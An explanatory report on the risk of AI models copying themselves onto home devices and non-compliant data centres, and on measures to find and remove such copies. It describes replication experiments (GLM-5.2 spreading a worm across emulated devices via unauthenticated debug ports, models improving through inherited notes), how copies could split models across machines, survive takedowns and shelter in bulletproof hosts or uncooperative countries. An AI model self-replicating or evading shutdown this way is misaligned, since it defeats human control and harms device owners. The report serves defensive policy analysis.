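In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model that fits on a laptop, had to get the slightly smaller Llama 3.1-8B running on nine types of unfamiliar hardware. These included a Mac, a PC with a gaming graphics card and a Jetson Nano, a small computer popular with hobbyists. Many human programmers fail at this step because each machine needs its own drivers and software versions. Qwen succeeded on eight of the nine.

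The researchers also let Qwen leave notes for its successors. Over six generations, its success rate at the installation task rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. Nobody retrained the model, so escaped copies could also get better at spreading just by passing on text files. Letting Qwen ask Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, for advice made no difference, because Qwen didn't ask useful questions.

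Another experiment used real devices. The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes with 4 GB of memory for about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). No single box could hold Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, so they split it across all 15. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of text) a second, or one every 2.6 seconds.

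The experiment closest to a real worm used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The researchers planted a worm on one and left a debugging port open without a login on the others. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had to find the other machines, copy the files to them, get Llama running and start the next worm. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model in the test completed every step.

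GLM-5.2 was too big for the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains. Turning off that server would have stopped the spread. Zhou and Freeman's warning that there would be no central point to shut off applies to a future worm directed by a model running on the infected devices.

In Palisade's tests, the similarly small Qwen3.6-27B did copy itself in some runs, but the prompt named the target server, which had an 80 GB accelerator.

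### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Huxiu's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026) explains the calculation. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of models' general ability, open-weight models with 30 billion parameters or fewer have gained about 13.7 points a year in a nearly straight line. Zhou and Freeman extended that line to GLM-5.2's score.

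The result is a rough estimate because two models with the same general score can differ a lot at long technical tasks, and GLM-5.2 has passed only a simplified test. By early December, nobody appeared to have published a test in which a small model completed the whole chain.

*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a hobbyist's test of a 1-billion-parameter model on a cheap 4 GB home computer. The model wrote 13 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, and passed six of eight checks. But when the prompt listed three devices it could control and told it to refuse requests for any others, it still tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list. The 4-billion-parameter version needed more memory than the computer could spare. A worm on such a device would have the same problem, because the model that runs quickly makes careless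 mistakes and the larger one doesn't fit.

### Did the study show self-replication?

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, thinks it didn't. According to Nolan, he pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the researchers told them to spread, and the target machines required no login. The Dispute Index lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and called the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

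Kurtzer is right on the narrow point that GLM-5.2 installed a different model and never copied itself. His objection to the open port is weaker. Most of the more than two million infected devices in the Kimwolf network were off-brand Android TV boxes, and many of those had an open debugging port. The instruction to spread matters for judging whether a model would ever do this unprompted, but it matters less for a recall, since a criminal could give the same instruction and the owners of the infected machines would still not have agreed.

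The study also gives little support to the most dramatic version of the warning. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that within a year AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet", according to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman describe much slower spread, with a doubling time of days.

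### How far do home-sized models trail the best ones?

The models that consumer hardware can run are probably six months to a year behind the best models. Epoch AI estimated that gap in August 2025 for open-weight models running on a top gaming graphics card, which then cost under $2,500.

Anthropic's more recent trend line roughly agrees. GLM-5.2 was available by July 2026, when Hugging Face used it to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 at the end of December would be at least five months behind it, and further behind the best closed models.

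A lag of this length can make a big difference. A security expert quoted by Live Science noted that the success rate of Anthropic's best models on Palisade's test rose from 6% to 81% within 12 months. But this protection doesn't last long. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 81%, came out in February 2026. If Epoch's estimate still holds, a model of similar general ability should fit on a home graphics card between August 2026 and February 2027.

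Benchmarks may overstate how capable small models are, because developers can tune the models for well-known tests. The gap between small and larger models could be wider on long, messy jobs such as replication. But Qwen3.6-27B scored 33% on Palisade's test, about twice Claude Opus 4.5's 16%, although Qwen had a much smaller file to move.

### Splitting a larger model across home machines

A copy could also use a bigger model by spreading it over several computers, as Zhou and Freeman did with the TV boxes. Each machine holds a few layers, does its part of the calculation and passes the result to the next. The chain has to finish one token before it can start the next, so

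time per token = number of machines × (network delay + calculation time on each)

If each gaming computer has room for 20 GB, a 500 GB model with a trillion parameters needs 25 of them. With a typical delay of 40 milliseconds between homes, the network alone takes one second per token, however fast the graphics cards are. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) measured about the same speed when they ran a 176-billion-parameter model on consumer graphics cards with *Petals*, a system for sharing models over the internet.

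Distance matters much less for slow devices. The 15 TV boxes were on one local network, but moving them to 15 different homes with a 30-millisecond delay between each would add only 0.45 seconds to the 2.6 seconds they already needed.

The table compares how long different set-ups would take to write 100,000 tokens. The speeds for gaming computers are estimates.

| Hardware | Model size (parameters) | Tokens per second | Time for 100,000 tokens |
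|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming computer with a 24 GB card | 27 billion | About 30 | 56 minutes |
| One 4 GB home computer (Saxton's test) | 1 billion | 13 | 2.1 hours |
| 25 gaming computers in different homes | 1 trillion | At most 1 | 28 hours or more |
| 15 TV boxes (Anthropic's test) | 26 billion | 0.39 | 71 hours |

Getting a model running on a new device takes about that much text. According to Huxiu, the study estimates that this would take the 26-billion-parameter model 71 to 150 hours and the 9-billion-parameter model 28 to 51 hours. At the larger model's pace, growing from one group of TV boxes to a network the size of Kimwolf would take 17 doublings, or 50 to 106 days if every attempt worked.

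Home machines are also unreliable. If each of the 25 gaming computers is switched on 95% of the time, all 25 are on at once only 28% of the time, so the copy needs spare machines. Needing every machine in a group to work helps defenders a little. Cleaning a random 20% of TV boxes would break up more than 96% of the groups of 15, provided they had no spares. The remaining boxes could form new groups, but finding each other would take time and create traffic that someone might notice.

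### Why the cloud and chip measures don't reach the home

A takedown needs a provider that controls the machine, and only the owner controls a home computer. Identity checks don't help because the copy isn't a customer. The internet provider's customer is the computer's owner, a victim whose identity the provider already knows.

Chip rules focus on data centres. US export controls leave out chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres if they score below 4,800 on total processing performance, the measure of chip speed used in the remote-access rule. NVIDIA's RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, scores about 2,300 and has the 24 GB of memory that a 27-billion-parameter model needs. Rules for exported chips could cover the RTX 4090 and 5090, which score above the limit, but they wouldn't cover a TV box.

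Many phones and PCs support attestation, meaning they can report whether they started with genuine software, and banking apps sometimes require this. But a genuine version of Windows can run almost any program, including an escaped copy, and off-brand TV boxes often can't produce a trustworthy report.

Some consumer devices restrict what software can run more tightly than any public cloud does. Games consoles and iPhones normally run only software the manufacturer has approved, so a copy would need either a security flaw or an approved app that can load any model. Console owners accept this loss of freedom, but most PC owners would not.

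### What happened when police took down botnets

A botnet is a network of infected devices under one operator's control. Police and security companies have been dismantling botnets for two decades, often on home computers whose owners didn't know they were infected, so these operations are the closest precedent for removing escaped AI copies from consumer hardware.

Emotet, which spread through infected email attachments, was one of the largest botnets. In January 2021, police in eight countries took over its control servers. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers over the preceding months. The police then used Emotet's own update system to send out a module that removed the program on 25 April. The operation kept Emotet offline for almost ten months. By mid-November, its operators were using computers infected by another botnet, TrickBot, to install it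 again. By March 2022, the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines, less than a tenth of the earlier number.

The FBI's removal of PlugX went further into private property. PlugX was spying software that spread on USB sticks, and its operators had abandoned one version while it was still spreading. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia paid $7 for the internet address that this version reported to, and saw between 90,000 and 100,000 infected machines contact it each day. French police began sending PlugX's built-in self-delete command to infected machines in 2024. The FBI obtained nine warrants to do the same in the United States, and had cleaned about 4,258 computers and networks by January 2025. The command didn't clean USB sticks, so one left in a drawer could infect a computer again, just as a stored weights file could be used to restart an AI copy after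 a cleanup.

BadBox is the most discouraging case, and the closest to Anthropic's TV boxes. Someone in the supply chain put malicious software on cheap Android devices before they reached the shops. The security company HUMAN found about 74,000 infected devices in 2023. In December 2024, Germany's cybersecurity agency made large internet providers redirect the traffic of 30,000 devices away from the botnet operators' servers. A successor had infected more than a million devices by March 2025. Google put the figure above ten million that July, when it sued the suspected operators. These counts come from different organisations and may not be comparable, but the botnet clearly outgrew the efforts against it. Redirecting traffic didn't remove the software, and factories kept shipping devices with it installed.

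In all three operations, defenders took over or blocked the channel through which the operators gave orders. An escaped copy that carries its own weights may not need outside orders. Copies might still exchange messages, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and investigators who broke into that channel could learn where other copies were, but they may not find a command to delete them. *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (BeauHD, 2026) quotes an Ars Technica report which notes that an AI worm could also change its methods to suit the device, unlike Mirai, a worm that infected cameras and routers in 2016.

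### Could manufacturers remove copies with an update?

A manufacturer can reach millions of devices without finding out which ones are infected. Since 2005, Microsoft has used Windows updates to distribute a tool that removes common malicious programs. Samsung went further in December 2016 with an update that stopped the remaining Galaxy Note 7 phones in the United States from charging, because their batteries could catch fire. Owners had already returned more than 93% of the 1.9 million phones, leaving up to 130,000 unreturned. The mobile network Verizon at first refused to deliver the update because a customer might need the phone in an emergency.

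An update to remove escaped copies would have to tell them apart from models that people run on purpose. If a million people use open-weight models at home and 1,000 computers host escaped copies, an update that deleted every model it found would delete the models of 1,000 innocent users for each escaped copy. A better update would tell the owner that an AI model is running and let them keep it or remove it. The message would have to come from a part of the system that the copy couldn't control, or the copy might answer it. Asking the customer is less reliable for a cloud provider, because the customer may be the AI.

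On a TV box the decision is easier, since hardly anyone chooses to run a language model on one, but off-brand boxes are the least likely to get updates. The manufacturer may have closed, and in the BadBox case the factory software was itself compromised. Forced updates would therefore work best on phones and PCs from large companies, which already have the best security.

### Internet providers can cut off a household

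Moving a model creates traffic that a home device doesn't normally produce. The Next Web's *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (2026) reports that Zhou and Freeman suggest internet providers look for large files passing between devices that don't usually communicate, and quarantine those customers.

The best opportunity to detect a copy is while it is being made. Once a model split across several machines is running, the machines exchange perhaps 10 kilobytes per token. At 0.39 tokens a second, that is about a fifth of the traffic of a music stream. An internet provider might still notice a TV box exchanging data with the same 14 unfamiliar machines all day, but the amount of data would not look unusual. Copying a 4.5 GB file stands out more, although online backups and home videos also produce uploads of that size.

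Quarantine has worked against simpler worms. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) ran a trial with 220 internet provider customers whose devices were infected by Mirai. When the provider restricted a household's connection and showed a page with cleaning instructions, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days. Emails alone worked no better than not notifying customers. Only 5% of customers had another infection in the next five months.

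An AI copy would be harder to remove than Mirai, which exists only in working memory and disappears when the device restarts. A copy could save its weights and start again after a restart. But quarantine immediately stops the household's copy from infecting other homes, so how quickly the provider acts matters more than how quickly the owner cleans the device.

The number of providers that take part also matters. If copies would double every six days with nothing removing them, their number falls only when the average copy spreads for less than 8.7 days. Suppose participating providers cut off an infected home after two days, and copies elsewhere last 30 days. If these providers serve 60% of homes, the average is 13.2 days and the copies keep multiplying. At 80%, the average is 7.6 days and their number falls. One country acting alone would cover far less than 80% of the world's homes, but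 it could still greatly reduce the number of copies on its own networks.

A false alarm would cut off somebody's work, medical alert device or phone service. Providers could limit the damage by blocking large uploads first and leaving emergency calls and ordinary browsing alone.

### Removing weights from public sites

Removing an open-weight model from Hugging Face and similar sites would stop its copies from downloading the file onto new devices. It wouldn't stop copies that already have the file, and people would soon share a popular model elsewhere.

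Removal would make copying slower and easier to detect. A home connection that downloads at 100 megabits per second can fetch a 4.5 GB file in six minutes, while receiving it from another home takes half an hour. The extra 24 minutes hardly matter when installation takes a day or more, but the internet provider could detect the upload.

Leaving the model up could sometimes be more useful. The site's records would show which IP addresses had downloaded it, and a sudden rise in downloads from home connections might be the first sign of an outbreak. The site could share those addresses with internet providers and require an account for further downloads. This would inconvenience legitimate users much less than deleting a model they depend on.

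### Security standards for new devices

More secure devices slow a worm without anyone having to find the copies. 量子位 gives the example of Britain, which has banned the sale of connected products with a universal default password since April 2024. For products sold from December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to fix security flaws, usually for at least five years.

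How much reducing the number of vulnerable devices slows the spread depends on what limits it. If copies spend most of their time looking for vulnerable devices, halving the number of devices roughly halves the speed of the spread. If they spend most of it installing a model at 0.39 tokens a second, as in Anthropic's estimates, halving the number of devices has much less effect until few are left.

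Standards also apply only to new products. If people replace a fifth of the remaining old TV boxes each year, and every new one is secure, about a third of the old ones will still be in use after five years. Many buyers will also keep choosing the cheapest box on an online marketplace, whose seller may ignore the rules. Customs checks and legal duties on marketplaces would do more to keep those boxes out of homes than a standard that only honest manufacturers follow.

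### Can the world live with some surviving copies?

Even a very large network of TV boxes would have little computing power for running AI copies. Two million boxes in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies. 量子位 gives their combined output as 80,000 tokens a second, equal to about 40 H100 accelerators. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second per copy, the total would be only 52,000, equal to about 26 H100s. At the rental price assumed earlier, $3 an hour each, anyone could rent 40 H100s for about $88,000 a month.

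This makes surviving copies on such devices much less worrying than the same number in a data centre. They would still be a nuisance, because most of the damage botnets do requires no AI. Two million devices can flood a hospital's website with traffic or hide the origin of other attacks.

At 30 tokens a second each, 10,000 gaming computers would produce 300,000 tokens a second, almost six times as much as the two million TV boxes. A recall that left copies on home graphics cards would be far riskier than one that left them on kitchen appliances, so owners of powerful PCs should get updates and warnings first.

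Surviving copies may also become more capable. A program that controls 10,000 computers can switch to a better model whenever a developer publishes new weights, and models that fit on those computers are only 6 to 12 months behind the best. The new model would strictly be a different AI, but it would have the same machines and notes. A group of copies that isn't capable enough to do much harm now could therefore become dangerous within a year without infecting more devices.

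ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic advises making devices harder for self-copying AI models to infect, but also preparing for "a world where they are here to stay". Internet users already live with ordinary worms in this way. The approach is reasonable for slow copies of a weak open-weight model, provided that someone keeps cleaning infected machines, but it would be a poor response to a stolen frontier model, which today needs a data-centre server or a slow chain of gaming computers.

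## What can be done about data centres that do not comply?

By one estimate, two million hijacked TV boxes could do about as much AI work as 40 data-centre accelerators, which fit in five servers. A single data centre whose operator refuses to shut down escaped AI copies could therefore be a more dangerous refuge than a huge network of household devices.

The measures that still work depend on the kind of operator. It might be a criminal business that ignores complaints, a company hiding smuggled chips, or a firm in a country that refuses to search. Other operators may be willing to help but use accelerators that no licensing scheme covers.

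| Where the copy is running | Would the operator stop it on request? | Would an expiring chip licence stop it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A host that ignores complaints | No | Yes, if its chips need licences | Seizing the servers, or cutting off their network or power |
| A site with smuggled chips | Possibly, if anyone knew whom to ask | Yes, if the authoriser knows which chips are missing | Better audits |
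| A site whose accelerators need no licence | Often | No | Ordinary takedowns, inspections |
| A country that refuses to search | No | Only on chips that a foreign authoriser licenses | Filtering its traffic, inspections under an agreement |

The answers about licences are hypothetical for now, because the accelerators on sale don't appear to need them.

### Hosts that ignore complaints

"Bulletproof" hosts are criminal businesses that rent out servers and internet addresses and promise to ignore complaints and police requests. One of the busiest was Virtualine, a Russian-speaking company. *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Virtualine received almost a fifth of the illicit payments to such hosts that researchers had tracked in 2026.

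*FBI seizes 'bulletproof' hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) reports that Virtualine advertised on cybercrime forums for "all illegal/black hat activities". In January 2026 it received complaints about one customer from authorities in Germany, Canada and Australia, an American child-protection organisation and a victim's lawyer. Prosecutors say it kept the customer, so it presumably would not have acted on a complaint about an escaped AI either.

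The U.S. Department of Justice announced on 27 October that authorities had seized virtualine.net, the domain of the hosting company Virtualine, which now shows a seizure notice (*“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation*, 2026). But losing a domain doesn't prove that a host is offline, as Reyes (2026) pointed out in *FBI Seizes Virtualine Bulletproof Hosting Domain*, and nobody appears to have published evidence since then that Virtualine's servers have stopped. The company also traded under at least five other names.

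A hosting company's domain serves mainly to attract customers. Customers' machines have numerical addresses that work without it, so a copy already renting a server from Virtualine might have kept running. The seizure also came nine months after the January complaints, which would be far too late for copies that double every three days.

A service can survive the loss of a domain. NightmareStresser sold attacks that flood websites with traffic. The Justice Department seized a domain connected to it in 2022, but the service continued to operate and customers used it in hundreds of attacks. The department seized the site in September 2026, according to *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026).

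Seizing the machines works better, and police can do this in any cooperating country, even if the host is registered elsewhere. CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider's Server at US Request* describes the seizure of a server belonging to the Italian provider Autistici/Inventati. In a separate operation in November 2025, Dutch police took about 250 physical servers that a bulletproof host was using, which also shut down thousands of virtual ones. Some bulletproof hosts rent machines or rack space from ordinary data centres, which can switch off the power even if the host won't.

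Operating licences could be used to shut down a host's accelerators without a landlord's cooperation. The authoriser could refuse to renew the licence of every accelerator the host was known to use, and if each licence lasted a day, all of them would stop within a day. Replacing a rack of accelerators would take the host much longer than registering a new domain, which can be done in minutes.

An accelerator licence would help little at present, because bulletproof hosts mostly rent out ordinary servers without accelerators. An escaped AI could still use those servers to store weights, relay messages or run a small model slowly.

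### Cutting a host off from the internet

A host depends on larger networks to carry its traffic. It announces its blocks of internet addresses to neighbouring networks, which pass the announcements on so that data from the rest of the internet can reach it. If all the neighbours ignore the announcements, the host's machines become unreachable from outside, with or without the owner's consent.

McColo was a Californian host whose customers controlled several large spam botnets. In November 2008, its two main network suppliers disconnected it, and worldwide spam fell by more than half almost immediately. A few days later, McColo briefly got back online through another network, and botnet operators used the time to move some of their control systems to Russia. Spam returned to roughly its old level within about four months.

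An escaped AI could use an even shorter gap, because a 500 GB model takes less than seven minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. The networks therefore have to act together and without warning, and keep refusing the host afterwards. If a host has four network suppliers and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all four agree is only 41%.

Cutting a data centre's network connection gives the police time to reach the building, even though the copies inside keep running and someone could carry the weights out on a disk.

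Sanctions put pressure on the companies that a host depends on. They freeze the host's assets within a country's reach and forbid that country's companies to do business with the host. SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026) describes the case of First VPN Service, which helped ransomware gangs hide their locations. European police took down its infrastructure in May 2026, and the United States sanctioned the company and its administrator in July.

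That order makes sense because sanctions are too slow to use first but can make it harder for a host to come back. Hosts can still set up new companies. The US Treasury sanctioned the Russian host Aeza in July 2025, and Aeza moved its operations behind a British company called Hypercore. The Treasury sanctioned Hypercore four months later.

### Where do smuggled chips go?

The owner of smuggled chips may be happy to stop an escaped AI, because a company that breaks American export rules doesn't necessarily want an intruder on its servers. But investigators may not know who has the chips, and the owner may not want to answer their questions.

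A prosecution from March 2026 shows how chips can be diverted. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment of three people, including a co-founder of an American server manufacturer. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming they were for its own use, then had servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. They allege that at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

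The defendants allegedly filled storage sites with thousands of dummy servers to fool the manufacturer's auditors. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies.

In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) gives a reason to be suspicious of the reported delivery of $2.5 billion worth of servers to a Bangkok firm. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. An inspector might have learned more from the firm's electricity bill than from counting boxes.

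Even an honest search for chips can produce confusing results. In late 2025, NVIDIA audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and couldn't find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips it had reportedly imported. NVIDIA later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 accelerators into China by the end of 2025. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

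The researchers combined two estimates. For the first, they started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and news reports together allege were diverted or missing, then lowered that figure to account for doubtful allegations and raised it to account for undetected cases. For the second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell. The second estimate was somewhat higher, but the two ranges overlap a lot.

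The weakest input is the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI's central estimate is 25%, influenced by figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range is 10% to 80%. Trade records also suggest large hidden shipments. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

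Epoch AI puts smuggled chips at about 3% of the world's AI compute, but they make up roughly a third of China's. At eight H100s per copy, they could run 82,500 copies of a trillion-parameter model. NVIDIA has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, which is a fair description of the global share but not of China's.

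### Would licences stop smuggled chips?

Nobody can remotely switch off the chips that smugglers have already moved. If those chips had needed operating licences, the licence issuer could have stopped them by refusing to renew. Unlike a takedown request, this would not have required finding the building or getting the owner's help.

The authoriser would still need to know which chips to refuse. In the alleged scheme, the company in Southeast Asia could have kept requesting licences for servers that were supposedly in its warehouse, then forwarded the licences to China. Before renewing a licence, the authoriser would therefore need evidence from a location check or an audit that the chip was where its owner claimed.

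Auditors could also test the hardware instead of reading its labels. They could disconnect a server from outside networks, request attestation reports from its chips and check the signatures against the sales records. A dummy server has no working chip to sign a report, and without a connection it couldn't forward the request to a real chip elsewhere. Even if only a tenth of the servers were dummies, testing 30 at random would give a 96% chance of finding at least one.

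Withholding spare parts and technical support would take too long to help with an outbreak. If 10% of a site's accelerators failed each year and nobody could repair or replace them, more than half would still be working after six years. Reuters reported in 2025 that small companies in Shenzhen were already repairing banned NVIDIA chips.

### Accelerators that never needed a licence

An American licensing law would give the US no control over accelerators that Chinese companies design and make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce 1.5 million of its Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 1.5 million will together have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the computing power NVIDIA is expected to ship this year.

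The main limit on Huawei's production is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an accelerator's processor. Huawei has relied partly on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. If it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028.

Comparing computing power understates how many copies these chips could host, because a copy first needs enough memory to load. Most of Huawei's 2026 chips have 128 GB each, so five could hold a trillion-parameter model that would need eight H100s. Allowing for versions with less memory, the year's output could host roughly 290,000 copies, compared with 110,000 on 880,000 H100s. Many of the copies on Huawei's chips would run slowly, though, because half the chips use cheaper memory that delivers data less than half as fast as an H100's.

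Huawei and Cambricon are also taking over China's AI chip market, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). Analysts expect Chinese-made chips to meet nearly all domestic demand, according to *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware). If they do, licences on American chips would cover few new data centres in China.

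Copies in those data centres can still be stopped. A Chinese cloud company can suspend an account on Huawei chips as easily as Amazon can suspend one on NVIDIA chips, and it has its own reasons to remove an intruder. The missing licence matters when the operator can't find a copy or won't stop it, because there is no other way to switch off the chip remotely.

China could run its own licensing scheme with its own keys, which would avoid giving another government power over its chips. Other countries would want to check that China's chips contained the licensing control. Barnett and colleagues suggest inspecting the factories. Only dozens of factories make advanced AI chips, so this would be easier than inspecting every data centre.

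Watching for new factories gets the top grade for technological readiness, inspecting existing ones gets the middle grade, and verifying that each new chip contains the required control gets the lowest. Factory inspections also do nothing about chips that customers already have.

### Can power and heat reveal a hidden data centre?

A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts (kW), and cooling might add another 3 kW. Nearly all of that power turns into heat that the building has to get rid of. At large sites, the signs of this power use and heat are hard to hide.

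| Accelerators | Copies of a trillion-parameter model | Power, including cooling | What could give the site away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 13 kW | Very little: some home car chargers draw as much |
| 800 | 100 | 1.3 megawatts | A large electricity bill, extra cooling units |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 130 megawatts | A substation and cooling plant that satellites can see |

An electricity company could identify a medium-sized data centre from its records, but foreign investigators would need the company's help. They could look for the largest sites using satellite photographs and heat images. Even an underground data centre needs a power supply and somewhere to release its heat.

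These clues are most useful for checking whether a country has declared all its large data centres. They are much less useful for finding copies, because satellites can't show whether anyone authorised the programs inside. Copies also don't need to be in one place. Ten thousand of them spread over 1,000 buildings would use about 130 kW per building, which could easily be mistaken for the power use of a small factory or a supermarket.

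### When a government refuses to search

A government obstructs a recall if it tolerates escaped copies on other people's machines or won't let anyone look for them. If a government steals a model and runs it on its own machines, those instances are not escaped copies, because the machines' owner has authorised them.

It may refuse because it doesn't believe the accusation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND crisis exercises in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought it might be nearly impossible, with current capabilities, to respond effectively to rogue agents that had spread so widely.

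Another government is more likely to act on an accusation it can check for itself. A useful request would therefore include the machine's internet address, the exact times of its activity, samples of the traffic, and an explanation of why the activity points to an escaped AI rather than to that government's own hackers.

An agreement could specify in advance what evidence would trigger a search and what inspectors would be allowed to do. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to regular inspections of data centres, or to continuous monitoring by inspectors or tamper-resistant cameras. Both would be easier if countries kept their AI chips in a small number of declared data centres, but moving the chips there would take significant work.

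Countries could limit what inspectors learn. For example, the operator could wipe and reinstall a suspect server while inspectors watched, so the inspectors would never read its data. This would stop the AI copy but destroy evidence that might lead to others. Inspectors would also have to arrive quickly or keep the server offline until they did, because the copy could move.

Governments would need to make such an agreement before an outbreak. Copies that double every three days could multiply 16,000-fold during six weeks of negotiations, provided they found enough machines.

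Without an agreement, other countries can still limit how many copies run outside the sheltering country. Suppose 1,000 copies remain there, and each starts a new copy abroad every 4.3 days. If other countries stop the average copy within two days, the number running abroad will level off at about 860. If network companies also block nine in ten attempts to spread across the border, the number falls to about 86.

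Other countries would have to keep this up for as long as the sheltered copies survived. The calculation also assumes that those copies don't multiply where they are sheltered. If they doubled every month, the number abroad would soon double every month too.

Foreign licences could give a reluctant government a reason to cooperate, since it might lose the use of its imported accelerators if it refused. But the same threat would encourage it to buy or make accelerators that don't need a foreign licence.

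### RAND's assessment of last resorts

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (November 2025), Vermeer examined three ways the United States might respond, alone and at short notice, if a rogue AI spread around the world and threatened humanity. Vermeer found no reliable option among an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI that would fight the rogue system.

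A high-altitude nuclear explosion produces a very short, intense pulse that creates high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. The strongest fields from each explosion would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

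Even then, the pulse might not disable the data centres, because a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside about tenfold, and large computing sites often have similar protection. The power grid would probably suffer more damage, which could cut off the AI's electricity but would also severely hamper the people trying to fight it. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

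Vermeer considered three ways to shut down the internet:

- The largest networks could withdraw the announcements that tell other networks where to send data. The US government would need control of nearly all these networks at once, and many are based abroad.
- The operators of the internet's root name servers, which help computers turn website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine of the 12 operators are in the United States, so this may be the most practical method. But stored records would keep most names working for up to a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead.
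- Engineers could disconnect the places where networks meet and the undersea cables between continents. There are more than 1,000 such meeting points and 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest meeting points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some.

All three would slow the spread of copies but would not stop those already running. People would then have to find and remove the copies without the internet, while hospitals, banks and other services struggled to operate.

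The specialised AI could take two forms. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would break into infected machines and delete the rogue AI. It could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever hardware it could find. Vermeer thought these tools more likely to work than the other options, but they remain speculative. A hunter/killer AI independent enough to win might itself escape human control, and restrictions to prevent that might make it too weak.

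Vermeer concluded that preventing such a crisis was essential, and that governments should plan and coordinate their responses beforehand. Vermeer deliberately left local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, out of the paper. If the authorities can identify the sites running the AI, Vermeer expects such measures to do less damage than a nuclear pulse and carry less risk of retaliation.
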